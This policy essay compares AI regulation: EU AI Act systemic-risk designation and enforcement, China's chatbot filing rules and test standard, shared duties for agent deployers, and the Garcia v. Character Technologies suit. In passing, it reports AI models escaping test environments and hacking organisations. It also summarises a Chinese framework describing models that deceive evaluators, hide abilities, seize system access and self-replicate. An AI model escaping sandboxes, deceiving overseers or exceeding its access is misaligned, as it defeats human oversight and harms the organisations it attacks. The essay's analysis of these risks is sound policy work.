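If the developer halves the model's error rate, the chance falls to 84%. If the agent company instead requires a person to approve risky commands, and the reviewers catch 95% of the mistakes, it falls to 17%. The developer would have to make its model 20 times more reliable to match that, while a small company can add an approval step within a week. In practice the reviewers would probably catch fewer than 95%, because people who approve hundreds of harmless commands stop reading them. The company could avoid that problem by not letting the agent delete anything.

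This argument is convincing for accidents but much weaker for deliberate misuse. A criminal who sets up an AI agent to hack other people's computers won't restrict its permissions, and someone who wants a nerve agent recipe needs only the model's answers. Safeguards in the model and monitoring by whoever hosts it are the main obstacles for those users. A law that put every duty on the companies granting access would therefore miss most of the biological and chemical risks listed in the statutes.

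This division is a reason to share duties. The model's developer would test what the model can do and publish the results, and a company that trains it further would repeat the tests its changes could affect. The agent company would limit permissions and keep logs, and the deployer would supervise. The AI Act already works roughly this way. Model providers must tell companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits, and those companies can complain to the Commission if a provider breaks the rules. Williams and her co-authors also think direct rules for downstream developers may be justified where those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

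Opponents can fairly say that shared duties multiply paperwork and let each company blame the next. Cost matters too, because most companies that fine-tune a model want a better customer-service bot and pose no catastrophic risk. The EU's July amendments extended relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, to support their growth. A duty to retest would be easier to defend if it applied only to modifications that are large, remove safeguards or add hazardous training data.

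That duty would apply to Composer. Settling the dispute over the state definition wouldn't bring Composer under the state laws, because its total compute is below 10^26 however a court counts it. Political pressure on Cursor has so far been about where its base model comes from. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company told two House committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Replacing Kimi wouldn't be easy, because the most capable and permissively licensed open models disproportionately come from Chinese laboratories, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. It also wouldn't change Cursor's duties under the state laws. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one American alternative, took about as much compute as Kimi K2.5, so a model built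 on it would also be exempt unless Cursor did far more training of its own.

To cover companies that train no models, lawmakers would need a test based on which systems an agent can access. They could require anyone who gives an AI agent unattended control of a power grid, a water system or a hospital network to limit its permissions, keep a record of its actions and report serious failures. Regulators already know who operates these systems, so they wouldn't have to estimate anyone's training compute. A revenue threshold would exempt many operators, since most American water utilities are small.

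## The EU's power to name a model below its threshold

The rules that determine whether the laws cover Composer all count someone's computing operations. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois have no similar provision, so if officials there became worried about a model such as DeepSeek-V3.2, they would have to ask the legislature to change the law.

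### How a model enters the category

Article 51 of the Act, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces in full, and the procedure in Article 52 work like this:

1. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks.
2. If its training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has such capabilities, and the developer must notify the Commission.
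3. The developer can send arguments with its notification that this model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments poorly substantiated, the model stays in the category.
4. The Commission can designate any other general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel.
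5. After six months, the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but only by giving objective, detailed and new reasons.

The burden of proof therefore depends on the compute threshold. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, its developer has to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to show that it matches those models in capability or impact.

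The capability test has no lower limit on compute. Article 52, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's online edition of the Act, requires any developer whose model meets that test to notify the Commission. Read literally, this applies without a designation, even to a company that matched the best models using little compute. In practice the company can't know whether its model qualifies, because the Act doesn't name any benchmark or passing score. The Commission could add official benchmarks, but that doesn't seem close. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note that put the systemic-risk criteria among its "de-prioritised" items for the year.

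The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and first met shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The type of alert that Article 52 mentions concerns a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, so a high benchmark score alone probably wouldn't justify one. The panel can't demand a developer's documents itself and has to ask the Commission to request them.

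### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash under Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for designation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from September 2026, is a good test case because its developer published enough to estimate its compute.

| Annex XIII criterion | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Favours designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 16 billion used on each token | No |
| Quality or size of the training data | 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 | Yes |
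| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | About 4.3 × 10^24 operations for pre-training | No |
| Types of input and output | Text, including computer code | Neutral |
| Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools | Comparable to the larger V4-Pro on DeepSeek's tests; 85.7% on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws; weaker on long scientific tasks | Mostly yes |
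| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Unknown | Unclear |
| Number of registered end-users | Unknown | Unclear |

The compute figure covers only pre-training. Later training and generating private synthetic data would have had to use 1.3 times as much compute as pre-training to bring the total above 10^25, which is possible but unlikely. DeepSeek therefore probably has only the Act's basic duties for this model, and doesn't have to test it for dangerous abilities unless the Commission designates it.

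The criteria about size mostly count against designation, and the presumption is already based on size, so the Commission would have to rely on the benchmarks. In an online answer about AI agents, it has indicated that autonomy and tool use can be decisive, though it calls its views on agents preliminary. Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably above the threshold, but V4.1-Flash scored higher on Moonshot's hacking test, so a regulator could reasonably ask why the law should treat K3.1 Pro as the riskier model.

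However, the Commission has to show that V4.1-Flash is equivalent to the most advanced models, not just that it beats K3.1 Pro. It almost certainly isn't equivalent to them. The larger V4-Pro did far worse than GPT-5.5 on CAISI's hardest hacking tests in the spring, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Other open models below the threshold also trail the best closed ones. If the Commission must prove equal capabilities, it will rarely be able to designate any of them.

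The word "impact" in Article 51 gives the European Commission more room to name a model below the threshold. The article refers to capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the top models, and the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise describes systemic risk as coming from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. A slightly weaker model that anyone can download, strip of its safeguards and run in secret might do as much damage as a stronger one behind a monitored service. Reading "impact" to cover such a model is plausible, but nobody has tested that reading in court. Annex XIII measures impact mainly by counting registered users, and people who download DeepSeek's weights don't have to register with the company.

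A developer could also object that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", so the argument again depends on how the model compares with the best models.

### No known designation so far

The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model. Article 52 also requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models, apart from trade secrets, and keep the list up to date (European Commission, *Article 52*), but no list seems to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell which developers have notified the Commission, or whether any has rebutted the presumption. A published rebuttal would help smaller developers by showing how far behind the best models a model has to be for the presumption to be rebutted.

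The missing list also makes it harder to judge how much protection the power gives, because the Commission may have considered models such as DeepSeek's and decided that they did not qualify, or it may not have looked at them.

### France, Germany and the 10^25 threshold

The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware mean the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art.

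By February 2025, critics had already questioned the threshold, arguing that efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning had weakened the link between compute and ability (LexisNexis, *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations*, 2025). The Commission's Joint Research Centre was then working with outside experts on the same problem. It published six of their reports, including one on training compute thresholds, and says the work informed the Commission's guidelines for model developers (Joint Research Centre, 2025).

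*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article for the news service MLex, reported that France and Germany had a different complaint and wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, was already above the 10^25 threshold. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher who helped draft the EU's code of practice, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already allows rebuttals, but only as an exception.

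The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. It wanted to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules, which later postponed the duties for high-risk systems. By February 2026 a review of the threshold was on its internal priority list for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. No change had become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 threshold apparently still applies.

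Raising the threshold to 10^26 would greatly shorten the list, since few of the models that Epoch AI counted above 10^25 in mid-2025 had estimates that high. Qwen3-Max and Composer 2 would lose their presumed status, and Kimi K3.1 Pro probably would too. A small office could then review the remaining files more closely. But for models between the two figures, the burden of proof would shift to the Commission. It would have to make a case for each one it wanted to keep on the list, which would be demanding because it doesn't seem to have used this power yet.

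### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for the products built on them (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Developers' duties began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission had no power to punish anyone and instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. Its official guidance page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and says the Commission plans to use its formal powers when the talks aren't enough.

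Since 2 August 2026 those powers have included:

- demanding documents and information, under Article 91;
- evaluating a model, under Article 92;
- requesting that a developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under Article 93;
- fining a developer, under Article 101.

A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so the company can't see what the evaluators are testing. Independent outside experts can carry out the evaluations, but the Commission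 has to consider any contracts they held with AI developers in the previous 12 months.

The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, got a request, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The Commission didn't publish the full list of recipients, so it's unclear whether it includes any developer below the threshold.

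The requests followed accidents over the summer. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Anthropic later admitted that one of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing.

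By October the EU was investigating both companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The exclusion could also apply to a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally, whether or not it is above the compute threshold.

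### Whether 36 people are enough

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites similar numbers from a Commission official, with 38 people in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole AI Office. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget.

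A rough calculation shows what a team of that size can do. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes four people eight weeks, or 32 weeks of work. If 36 people each work 46 weeks a year, they have:

36 × 46 = 1,656 weeks of work

That is enough for about 50 evaluations if they do nothing else, or about 17 if they can spend a third of their time on them. Outside experts would add some capacity. But the models above the threshold could use up all 17, and each serious update to one may need another evaluation. That would leave little time to search for strong models below the threshold.

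The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Chloé Touzet of the safety organisation SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few developers with the most capable models. That is sensible advice for a small office, but it would make designating a cheaper model a low priority.

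Critics also disagree about which dangers should come first. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), warned the Commission against spending all its effort on hacking and loss of control, because the Act also protects fundamental rights. The Trump administration may object too, because it treats European action against American technology companies as an attack on American business, and most of the developers above the threshold are American. Designating a Chinese open model might draw fewer objections from Washington, but it would do little to reassure developers that the Commission chooses its targets on technical grounds.

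### What designation can and can't fix

In principle, designation addresses most of the complaints about fixed compute thresholds. It depends on a model's capabilities or impact, so a regulator can take account of better training methods, distillation and heavy use of inference compute. The Commission can designate a strong model below the threshold, while rebuttal lets a developer seek an exemption for a weak model that crossed it through inefficient training. Revenue is not a criterion, so the Commission can designate a start-up's model however little the company earns, although a large number of users counts in favour of designation.

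The main weakness of this power is timing. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows a model will cross the threshold, which is often before training ends. A developer that honestly believes its model is ordinary and below the threshold gives no such warning, so officials will usually hear about the model on the day of release. If the weights are public by then, a designation can still make the developer assess the risks, fix what it still controls and report serious incidents, but it can't protect anyone from the copies already downloaded.

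Frequent releases further shorten the period in which a designation is useful. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September. If the Commission had taken four months to test V4-Pro, hear DeepSeek's objections and decide, V4-Pro would have remained the company's newest model for about one month after the designation. V4.1-Flash came from a new pre-training run, so the Commission would probably have had to start again with that model.

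The law also makes the evidence hard to collect. Article 92 lets the Commission investigate systemic risks only in models already in the systemic-risk category. It can evaluate other models only to check whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Commission could reply that it is checking compliance with the duty to notify, which applies to any developer whose model matches the best ones. But a developer could call this circular, because the Commission would need the test results to show that it had been entitled to run the test. Officials can download open-weight models like anyone else, which avoids the problem. It would matter most for a closed model from a small company. The emergency power to keep a model off the market has a similar limit, because it requires initial evidence of an infringement, and a developer without safety duties isn't breaching any.

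Developers can fairly complain that this power creates the kind of uncertainty that compute thresholds are largely meant to prevent. A company planning a training run of 6 × 10^24 operations knows it is below the threshold, but not whether the Commission will later judge the model equivalent to the best ones. It may have to prepare a risk assessment just in case, and a small company could decide not to offer the model in Europe.

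Official benchmarks would reduce it, but they have problems of their own. A published test lets a company tune its model to score just below the line. Test results are also noisy. Suppose the line is 50% on a test with 200 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 47%. The typical random error is:

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The model would then score 50% or more about one time in five by luck alone. Secret tests and repeated runs would make the result more reliable, but developers would know less in advance. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) makes the related criticism that providers' own criteria still partly define what "frontier" and "safe" mean. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind companies' safety claims, such as when to stop testing, which would not require companies to make particular choices.

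The Commission defends its approach by arguing that cooperation gets results. In its guidance, it credits a year of dialogues with improving how developers assess and reduce systemic risks, and most of the relevant developers have signed the code of practice. Researchers and campaigners replied in an open letter before August that the system's credibility depends on using penalties "in appropriate circumstances". Touzet, whose organisation helped write the letter, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Both positions concern companies that already talk to the AI Office, whereas a developer below the threshold has little reason to start, since doing so could lead to a designation.

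The Commission could ask every developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^24 operations to submit its own test results for hacking, biology and autonomy a month before release. This modest addition would help more than a larger fine. It would cover DeepSeek's recent models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and most of the companies behind them already run such tests. It would probably require a change to the Act, because the duties for ordinary models deal with documentation and copyright. A dishonest developer could send flattering results, but officials would at least know which models to download on release day.

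## China's rules for every public chatbot

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to anyone who offers a chatbot, an image generator or a similar product to the public in mainland China. They have no threshold for training compute or revenue, so they cover a two-person start-up as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other agencies on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' legal note *China* (2023). They took effect that August.

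The Chinese system covers far more developers than the American and European laws do, but it tests their models mostly for forbidden or unlawful content and hardly at all for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

### Who has to comply

Article 2 applies the Measures to people and companies that use generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China by producing text, images, audio, video or other content. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The exemption covers a bank whose staff use a model internally, and it would cover a laboratory that trains the largest model in the country until the laboratory opens a service to the public.

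A broader draft from April 2023 covered companies that developed generative AI as well as those that used it, and services that reached the public indirectly as well as directly. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that the final text dropped the word "develops" and kept only direct services.

Article 17 reserves the heaviest duties, a security assessment and an algorithm filing, for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly those that could sway what people think or move them to act. Officials seem to read this broadly. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 study by Bit Wise on the site ChinaTalk, drew on Chinese official documents and interviews with lawyers who guide companies through the process. It found that filing generally applies to every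 chatbot or image generator open to the public, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses.

### What a small provider has to do

Suppose a company with ten employees trains a small model and wants to offer it to Chinese schoolchildren as a homework helper. On Bit Wise's account, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The company files its algorithm in a national registry that dates from 2022, giving its name, the type of service and a self-assessment. This is largely a formality.
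2. It tests the model and submits a security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the provincial CAC office accounts on the unreleased service. Officials, or contractors working for them, question the model.
4. If the answers don't satisfy them, the company trains the model further and tries again.
5. Once officials accept the filing, the company can launch.

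A company that only calls another developer's filed model through a programming interface faces lighter requirements. It must register with the local CAC office and show users the model's name and filing number.

After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service, keep records, and report to the authorities. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, officials can suspend the service. These rules apply regardless of revenue, whereas California's fines apply only to large developers.

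The Cyberspace Administration of China's November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that by 31 October 2026 providers had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications that call filed models. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the figures at 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. These figures count services, and one company can have several.

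### The national standard

The test in step 2 comes from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its code, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, not compulsory. But its introduction says it supports filing and registration, so a provider that ignored it would have trouble completing them. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and MiniMax helped draft it.

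The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups, and a provider must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism or pornography, spreading false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
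| Commercial violations | 5 | Breaches of copyright, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, use of someone's likeness, harm to health | 20 |
| Unfitness for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them about the first two groups. For the assessment, a tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. People check one sample of answers, and software checks another.

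A separate test covers refusals. The provider writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and the tester samples at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing every political question.

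The rules also cover training data. A provider can't use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. The provider must keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week.

None of the 31 types explicitly covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though some could still apply. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably endanger national security, and the first group ends with a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits. But a provider can fill its question bank without writing any questions about chemistry. The tests also cover only what a model writes, so they wouldn't measure whether an agent can break into a network.

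Adding a weapons category to the list wouldn't fix this, because the pass marks are averages. Suppose officials added one with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that answered every one with working instructions, and behaved perfectly otherwise, would score:

(1,000 − 25) / 1,000 = 97.5%

That is well above the 90% it needs. The refusal test wouldn't catch the failure either. If 20 of the 500 questions covered the new risk, which is the minimum, a draw of 300 would include about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would still refuse 96% of what it should. An average works tolerably for insults, where an occasional slip does limited harm, but a hazard that could kill thousands of people needs its own pass mark.

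### Weapons and loss of control in Chinese documents

Chinese officials write about catastrophic risks mostly in non-binding documents. The main series is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published each September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance.

The first version already said that future AI might seek resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. The second, in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found that it also covered weapons in more detail. It warned that extremists could get nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge through AI systems, and recommended keeping sensitive data in those fields out of training.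 Moonshot similarly kept cyberattack material out of training when it made Kimi K3.1 Pro.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, describes models that take system access without permission, deceive the people evaluating them, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It mentions models that escaped test environments and broke into real systems, which matches the accidents at American companies last summer. It also lists cyberattacks that agents start on their own while pursuing a legitimate task, and acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards of open models, whose developers can't then repair every copy. The framework sorts risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, but not by training compute.

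The framework is advisory, and a company that ignores it can still get its chatbot filed. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the 2025 version, explains that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC was in no hurry to issue further binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

Recent binding law has added little on catastrophic risk. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a clause on AI, but *AI Safety in China #23* reports that it creates no new legal requirements. The report is by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese AI safety policy from the original texts. A binding regulation that took effect on 15 July covers AI companions, products that imitate a person and offer emotional company. Its best-known provision protects children, as the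 title of Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* indicates.

Guidelines on AI agents, which the CAC and other agencies issued in May, come closer. According to The Straits Times, they list "operational loss of control" as a risk and call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and for users to keep the final decision over what an agent does.

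A general AI law could make some of this mandatory. China's planning agency said in July that it was speeding up work on one, according to a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that leading legal scholars have included extreme risks in their proposals for such a law. No official draft appears to be public.

### What the Chinese system leaves out

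The Measures don't apply to a chatbot that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad, because it doesn't serve the public in mainland China. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for approval at home. The people most exposed to such a model are outside China, and if its training also stayed below the American and European thresholds, its developer may have no obligations under any of these laws.

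Downloadable weights leave a larger gap. When DeepSeek runs a chatbot for the Chinese public, it has to file the service. Someone who downloads the same model and runs it at home doesn't have to file anything, because they aren't providing a service to the public. The standard's safeguards, such as keyword lists, monitoring staff and the suspension of abusive users, all depend on a provider that can see the conversation. Publishing the weights may not count as providing a service either, but the wording of Article 2 doesn't settle the question.

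Beijing has so far accepted the open release of advanced Chinese models. Graham Webster observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press) that officials didn't treat the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models win foreign users and goodwill, and they compete with expensive American ones. Officials did talk to Chinese companies in July about export limits that might include open models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Part of the aim was to keep Chinese technology from leaking, which is a separate concern from misuse. China had new export controls on AI by late October, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described as "not the end of open weight". Officials may yet sort open models into tiers by risk, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing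 Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

The exemption for internal use matters most for the strongest models. A Chinese laboratory could spend a year using a model internally that is far more capable than its public ones, with agents writing its code and managing its servers, and the Measures wouldn't require it to tell anyone. American law is stricter, because large frontier developers must give the states summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use.

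### How strictly officials check

Researchers disagree about whether the filing works as a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, wrote that many firms now only have to register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan concluded that officials treat registration more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until the model satisfies them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, although the lawyers contradicted each other on details and the procedure kept changing. The interviews date from the first half of 2024, when the CAC was already struggling with the number of filings and considering reserving the full process for riskier models.

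The public record can't settle the matter because the CAC publishes only the filings it accepts. One of Bit Wise's lawyers says a company can't really fail, because it can adjust its model and try again, though some may repeat this for a long time.

Other evidence suggests that enforcement is active but that many products do not comply. By July 2026 a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the official lists at the end of October. The campaign may have counted many products that never needed a filing, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

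Officials see weaknesses too. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September that there was an urgent need for regular expert testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another expert quoted there described a plan to combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and official spot checks. The Georgetown centre that translated the standard also doubts that its stricter parts can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete hard and replace their models quickly.

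### Six cases under Chinese and American rules

The table compares the Chinese rules with the three American states' laws. It assumes that each product is available in the places concerned.

| Case | China | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up's homework chatbot, trained with 10^23 operations | Filing and tests before launch | No duties |
| App that calls a filed model | Local registration | No duties |
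| DeepSeek's public chatbot running a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations | Filing and tests before launch | No duties |
| The same model, downloaded and run privately | No duties | No duties |
| Evo 2, offered online to biologists | Probably no filing, since DNA sequences don't sway opinion | No duties |
| Model above 10^26 operations, used only inside a company with $10 billion in revenue | Exempt | Safety framework and summaries of internal risks |

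A rule for every public chatbot therefore covers the ordinary products that the compute thresholds exclude, but it misses some of the most capable systems that the thresholds were meant to cover. Neither approach covers a private copy of an open model or a specialised tool such as Evo 2.

The cost to a small firm is real but bearable. The standard calls for people to check at least 1,000 answers, 600 refusal tests and 4,000 items of training data for a text model. At two minutes each, that comes to:

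5,600 × 2 minutes ≈ 187 hours

One employee could do this in about five weeks. Writing 3,000 questions and compiling the keyword library would take longer, and the company has to update the questions every month. Each extra round with the regulator also delays the launch. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* argues that the rules overburden providers and that filtering training data for politics makes models less useful. Still, more than a thousand services have completed the process, and an app built on a filed model avoids most of the work. A Californian start-up might spend more on a full safety framework, but the state's law exempts nearly all start-ups.

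Universal coverage costs the regulator more than it costs any one firm. The CAC accepted 133 filings in September and October, a rate of about 800 a year. If each got the 32 weeks of staff time assumed earlier for a thorough European evaluation, the work would need:

800 × 32 / 46 ≈ 560 full-time evaluators

The provincial offices share the work, and checking a homework chatbot doesn't need 32 weeks. But a regulator that examines every public chatbot has less time for the few models that could help someone build a weapon, which is the argument for thresholds.

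### Safety groundwork or censorship

Some analysts see the filing system as a foundation for stronger safety rules. Bit Wise points out that Chinese officials get access to a model before the public does and can block its release if they object to what they find. If the system works as a licence, it could become a powerful tool against future frontier risks. Officials wouldn't need to estimate a developer's training compute or guess which start-up to watch, because companies come to them before launching. TC260 could add a test for whether models give help with pathogens by amending a standard, which is quicker than passing a law.

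China may be moving in that direction. Concordia AI reports that TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and that a major state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark. At July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

Critics answer that the system was designed to control content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from that of Western researchers. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected the CAC's own tests to put content first. The group Human Rights in China (2026) cites a July report by two research organisations that found political requirements are increasingly part of China's technical standards for generative AI. On this view, stronger tests before launch would also mean stronger censorship,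 since the same officials would run both.

The standard supports the critics on what the system does now. Three years after the Measures, the first risk type it lists is still incitement to subvert state power, and a model could pass every numerical test without being asked a single question about a virus. The case for the system as a foundation depends on what officials might add later. They have had a written list of catastrophic risks since 2024 but have not made any of them a condition of filing.

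Another country could adopt China's register without its political tests. The United States would probably have to leave them out, because approving chatbots according to their opinions would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. Every company that offers a general-purpose model to the public could submit a short filing with a test account and results from hacking and biology tests. This would cost less than the Chinese procedure, and officials would learn about capable models below the compute thresholds. The requirement would have to cover publishing weights as well as running a service, or developers could avoid it, as they can in China, by releasing the weights and leaving others to run the model.

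## Garcia v. Character Technologies: liability law where no AI statute applies

Unlike China's filing rules, which apply before a chatbot reaches the public, liability law applies after somebody is hurt. It lets injured people or their families sue a company of any size, however little compute it used. The best-known American AI case of this kind concerned one boy's death, far below the state laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the court had to answer questions that a catastrophe would also raise.

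### A lawsuit over one chatbot

Character.AI is an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and real people. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became intensely attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants were Character Technologies, which made the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

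Character Technologies raised $193 million in 2023, which is little compared with the budgets of the leading laboratories. Even if the state laws had existed, it would almost certainly not have been a frontier developer, because the first models estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training came out in 2025.

American law offers several ways to sue over an injury:

- **Negligence** makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, if they owed the victim a duty of care.
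- **Product liability** makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. The defect can lie in the design, in the manufacture or in missing warnings, and in many states the victim needn't prove carelessness.
- **Strict liability** means liability without fault. It also applies to abnormally dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay for a bite however careful they were.

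Garcia relied mainly on negligence and product liability, and also accused the companies of deceptive trade practices. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest proceed. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case before anyone had gathered evidence, so Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

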